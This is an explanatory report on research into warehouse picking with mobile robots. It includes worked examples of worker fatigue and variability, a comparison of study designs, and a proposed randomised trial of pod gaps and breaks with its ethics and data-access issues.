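Lorson, Fügener and Hübner (2022), in *New team mates in the warehouse*, set out the most detailed agenda on behaviour. They built a framework from existing theory, interviewed warehouse managers, equipment suppliers and other experts to find the most important problems, and searched the literature for studies of those problems, finding only 13. The table simplifies their seven issues and some of the questions they raise.

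| Situation | Questions for research |
|---|---|
| Inspecting goods that a machine cannot judge | Should the machine suggest an answer, or will people then check less carefully? |
| Stowing with mobile robots | Should each worker keep one robot or share several? |
| Picking beside picking robots | How does the share of robots affect people's output and their willingness to stay? |
| Dividing picks between people and robots | Who should assign the tasks, and how much freedom should people have? |
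| Picking at a fixed station | How much choice prevents boredom, and does a visible backlog change the pace? |
| Packing with a robot | Which steps should the robot take, given the worker's skills and personality? |
| Packing with augmented-reality glasses | Which tasks suit the glasses, and how do they affect the wearer? |

Researchers have begun to answer the second question by studying swarms and leading or following a robot, mostly in simulations and a laboratory. The fifth question is further from an answer. Suppliers have designed the stations to remove most of the thinking from the work. One manager reported "mental impoverishment" among the people who work there and said, "No one wants to do this job anymore."

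One obvious remedy, giving pickers more choice, could reduce output. Lorson and colleagues cite a comparison of picking technologies that found higher efficiency where workers felt less autonomy. Displays may also affect performance. A manager told the researchers that shifts performed differently depending on the backlog of orders shown on the station's screen, and a supermarket study found that people worked faster with their own queue than with a shared one.

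Managers also reported that motivation and performance rose when robots arrived, but that the effect faded. A three-month pilot could therefore measure mostly this temporary effect. Lorson and colleagues recommend studying how people behave through experiments, surveys and observation in working warehouses, then including that behaviour in the planning models.

This research agenda relies on what managers and suppliers notice, and they are more likely to notice resignations than workers' shoulder pain. *The Future of Warehousing* (2025), an MIT study of skills, training and new roles, has a similar limitation because its 322 survey respondents were people who make decisions about warehouse technology. Pickers might rank the research questions differently.

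### Robots that adjust to the worker

Researchers at MIT's Digital Supply Chain Lab propose using AI to improve how people and robots work together. In *AI Can Improve How Humans and Robots Work*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, they classify warehouse tasks by how much human skill they need and how independently the robot works. Either the person or the robot can lead. The researchers class pod systems as "elementary" collaboration. An "advanced" system would use AI to adapt the robots to people.

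The researchers see five uses for AI: helping robots understand their surroundings, letting workers instruct them by voice or video, tailoring robots to individual workers, improving performance on each task, and analysing data to find further improvements. Tailoring robots to individual workers is the most relevant to the pace of work, because a robot could then slow down as its human partner tires.

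The article gives examples of companies that use AI but no trial of robots that match their pace to workers' fatigue. These robots would need a measure of fatigue, either from more monitoring or estimated from a falling pick rate. The same software could send more pods to anyone who still seemed fresh. Whether matching the pace protects workers depends on whether the company sets the software to limit fatigue or to use up spare capacity.

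*Synergy Over Spiral* (2025) uses a mathematical model of robot-assisted picking to examine trust and fatigue together, and identifies the interaction between them as a research gap. For instance, a picker who distrusts a robot may get tired from repeatedly checking it, and a tired picker may become less patient with its mistakes. A study would need to measure both trust and fatigue to detect this interaction.

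### What changes when workers vary and tire

Many planning models assume that workers are identical and never tire. The CARVS simulation of mobile robots, for example, set every loading stop at exactly 10 seconds. A version of the pod-station example shows how much these assumptions can leave out.

Suppose a worker takes 13.5 seconds to pick from each pod, and the next pod is ready 15 seconds after the current one arrived. The station then handles 240 pods an hour. If half the pods take 7 seconds and half take 20, the average picking time is the same, but the worker still has to wait after each fast pick, and each slow pick delays the next pod by five seconds. The average time between pods rises to 17.5 seconds, and the station handles 206 pods an hour, 14% fewer. A longer queue would recover most of the loss, so a planner who assumes that every pick takes the same time may leave too little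 room for robots to wait.

Fatigue can change which plan is best. In the next example, a worker who never waits for pods starts at 9 seconds per item, or 400 items an hour. A worker who tires takes 0.9 seconds longer per item for each hour of continuous work, and a ten-minute break restores the original speed. The averages include break time.

| Ten-minute break after every | Tireless worker, items per hour | Tiring worker, items per hour |
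|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 384 | 323 |
| 2 hours | 369 | 337 |
| 1 hour | 343 | 327 |

The worker who tires produces 4% more with a break every two hours than with a break every four hours, the schedule a planner who ignored fatigue would choose. But if the worker slowed by only 2% an hour, four-hour blocks would produce 369 items and two-hour blocks 362. The right schedule depends on how fast people tire at that kind of station, which a planner has to measure.

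Newer models include physical effort. Ma, de Koster and colleagues (2025), in *Trading off travel distance and fatigue*, looked for plans for a pod system that reduce both the energy pickers spend and the distance robots travel. Batching orders cut the pickers' energy use by more than 35% and the robots' distance by more than 70%. The two goals can conflict when the nearest pod holds the item on a high or low shelf and a more distant pod holds it at a comfortable height. *Optimization of Robotic Mobile Fulfillment System Considering Robot Efficiency* also plans storage by shelf level to save both effort and robot time.

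Energy is an incomplete measure of fatigue because it leaves out boredom and the strain on a particular joint. A picker can also use less energy per order without using less over the whole shift, for example if each order takes 35% less energy but the manager sends the picker 54% more orders.

### What each kind of study can identify

Better models need evidence about people, and the main research designs supply different parts of it.

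| Design | What it can identify | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The effect of a new rule if people behave as assumed | Cannot reveal how people really respond |
| Laboratory experiment | People's immediate response to one change | Too short for injuries, quits or lasting boredom |
| Staggered rollout | Effects on whole sites, including jobs | Sites that change first may differ from the rest |
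| Randomised field trial | The effect of a change on real workers | Needs a company to leave the choice to chance |

Simulation makes it practical to test many rules. Merschformann and colleagues compared 1,620 combinations of rules, more than any warehouse could try on its staff. A laboratory is better for isolating a cause. Hosseini, Le Blanc and colleagues (2024) used an experimental warehouse to study how workload and autonomy together affect boredom and performance when people pick with an automated vehicle. They could control both conditions, whereas in a real warehouse the busiest jobs may also be those with the least autonomy.

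In a staggered rollout, a company introduces a technology at some sites before others, and researchers compare how outcomes change in the two groups. Suppose injuries rise from 6.0 to 6.6 per 100 workers at the first sites to get robots, and fall from 6.0 to 5.7 at sites still waiting. Without robots, the first sites should also have improved by 0.3, so the estimated effect of the robots is 0.9 more injuries per 100 workers. This estimate is valid only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. A company that starts with its busiest or most dangerous sites breaks this assumption.

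Choosing the order of the sites by lot would solve that problem. Amazon's plan to copy the Shreveport design at about 40 sites would be a good opportunity to do this, since the injury study of 141 centres had to compare sites that the company had chosen. Researchers could also use a rollout to study how hiring changes across a building, which they cannot do with an experiment at individual stations. But once every site has robots, no site without them is left for comparison, so effects that take five years to appear would be hard to detect.

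Field experiments with pickers have been small. *Comparative study on the effects of granting more decision autonomy* describes a three-week test of a system that gave pickers more say over their work, conducted in a real warehouse with 18 volunteers. The researchers compared each volunteer's job satisfaction, motivation, heart rate and output under this system and another. They also ran a second experiment in a laboratory for greater control.

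Comparing participants with themselves removes fixed differences in speed between them, which is valuable with so few people. However, volunteers may be unusually keen on autonomy, and three weeks is too short to study injuries. Eighteen people working for three weeks do about one year of full-time work in total, so at Amazon's 2024 rate of 6 injuries per 100 full-time workers, they would have an average of 0.06 injuries.

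### A trial of pauses and breaks

A longer trial could test whether pickers need a slower flow of pods, more rest or both. Suppose a site has 100 picking stations, each staffed across the week by the equivalent of four full-time workers. Pickers take an average of 1.5 items from each pod, spend 9 seconds on each item and wait 3 seconds between pods.

The researchers would randomly choose half the stations to receive pods with 4.5-second gaps instead. Within each half, they would randomly give half the stations an extra five-minute break every hour. The table shows the expected number of items per paid hour if nobody changes how fast they handle goods.

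| | Three-second gaps | 4.5-second gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Usual breaks | 327 | 300 |
| Five extra minutes every hour | 300 | 275 |

Each change on its own reduces output by 8%. Either way, the worker handles goods for 45 minutes of each hour and has 15 minutes without handling. Slower pods spread all 15 minutes over pauses of a few seconds, while the extra break puts five of them together. Comparing the two groups would show whether the same amount of rest does more good when five minutes of it come in one block or when all of it is scattered between pods. If people with an extra break averaged 310 items instead of 300, they would have recovered more than a third of the lost output by working faster.

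The draw should be done within each storage zone, so that all four groups have similar goods and robot traffic. Workers, including new hires, would also need to be randomly assigned to a group and stay in it for the year, because managers might otherwise send their fastest pickers to the fastest stations. At the slower stations, the software would hold each waiting pod until the gap had passed.

Keeping the quota unchanged would distort the comparison. A quota of 300 items an hour allows 12 seconds per item, and the longer gaps between items at the slower stations would leave workers only 9 of those seconds for handling, compared with 10 at the faster stations. Managers would therefore have to judge everyone by handling time alone.

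Four outcomes matter:

- **Output:** items per paid hour, including breaks and waiting time.
- **Errors:** wrong items and stock mistakes, checked by staff who don't know which group the picker was in.
- **Injuries:** severe and non-severe cases per hour worked, with first-aid visits and a monthly question about pain as earlier signs of trouble.
- **Quits:** everyone who leaves, counted in their original group, with a short interview about the reason.

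Running the trial for a full year would cover the peak seasons and let any novelty wear off. An outside safety monitor should be able to stop the trial if one group starts to get hurt more often.

One site would be enough to measure output. If pickers' normal speeds had a standard deviation of 20%, a comparison of 200 workers with 200 others would have a standard error of about 2%. Using each person's earlier speed as a baseline would reduce that error. The analysis would have to account for workers sharing stations, because a badly placed screen slows everyone who uses it.

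Detecting a change in injuries would take a much larger trial. At 6 injuries per 100 workers, the site would have about 24 in a year. A 25% reduction would typically produce 12 injuries in one half and 9 in the other, a difference that could easily happen by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting that reduction, the researchers would need about 7,300 full-time workers for a year, or 18 such sites. Amazon has enough robotic centres for this, but few other companies do.

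Output would fall by about 8% on average across the four groups. Making up the loss with extra labour at $30 an hour would cost roughly $2.1 million at one site and $38 million at 18. A company could reasonably start with one site, look at output, errors and reported pain, and extend the trial only if the slower pods or longer breaks seemed to help.

### Access, consent and the right to publish

Outside researchers can already use American injury records, but the public totals cover a whole site for a year and do not show which station an injured person worked at or how quickly the pods arrived. The company holds the scan records that could show this, and only the company can change the time between pods.

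Companies sometimes agree to experiments. Alibaba let researchers randomise packing instructions for hundreds of thousands of packages, although data on box choices is less sensitive than data on injury rates. The retailer in Kowalski's survey appears only under the pseudonym Sigma. Anonymity can make a company more willing to take part, but it makes the results harder for others to check. Cheon and Erickson worked without access to Amazon's warehouses so that they would remain free to publish.

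A written agreement could resolve most of this before the trial starts. It might give the company 60 days to remove trade secrets from a draft but no power to block the paper. Researchers could publish output as an index, with the ordinary stations set at 100, to show the effect of a longer break without revealing the pick rate. They should also publicly register the design and main outcomes in advance. If companies can withhold disappointing trials, the published ones will make automation look better than it is.

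The company's consent does not cover its workers. A temporary picker may feel unable to refuse the firm that decides whether to renew their contract. Workers therefore need a way to return to an ordinary station without giving managers a reason. Researchers would still count those who switch in their original group, because leaving out everyone who disliked the faster stations would hide part of the effect.

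Managers should not see individual workers' answers about pain or fatigue, because those answers could affect someone's job. Data protection law may also limit how long anyone can keep detailed records. France's highest administrative court objected to Amazon's blanket storage of data for 31 days, so a year-long trial there would need a specific justification and would probably have to remove names early.

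Workers in some states could collect part of the evidence without their employer's participation. In New York, where warehouse workers can request their speed records, a union could combine those records with its members' reports of pain. The study could find stations where a high pace and frequent pain occur together, and the employer could not stop its publication. However, the volunteers would not be a random sample, and nobody would control the pods.
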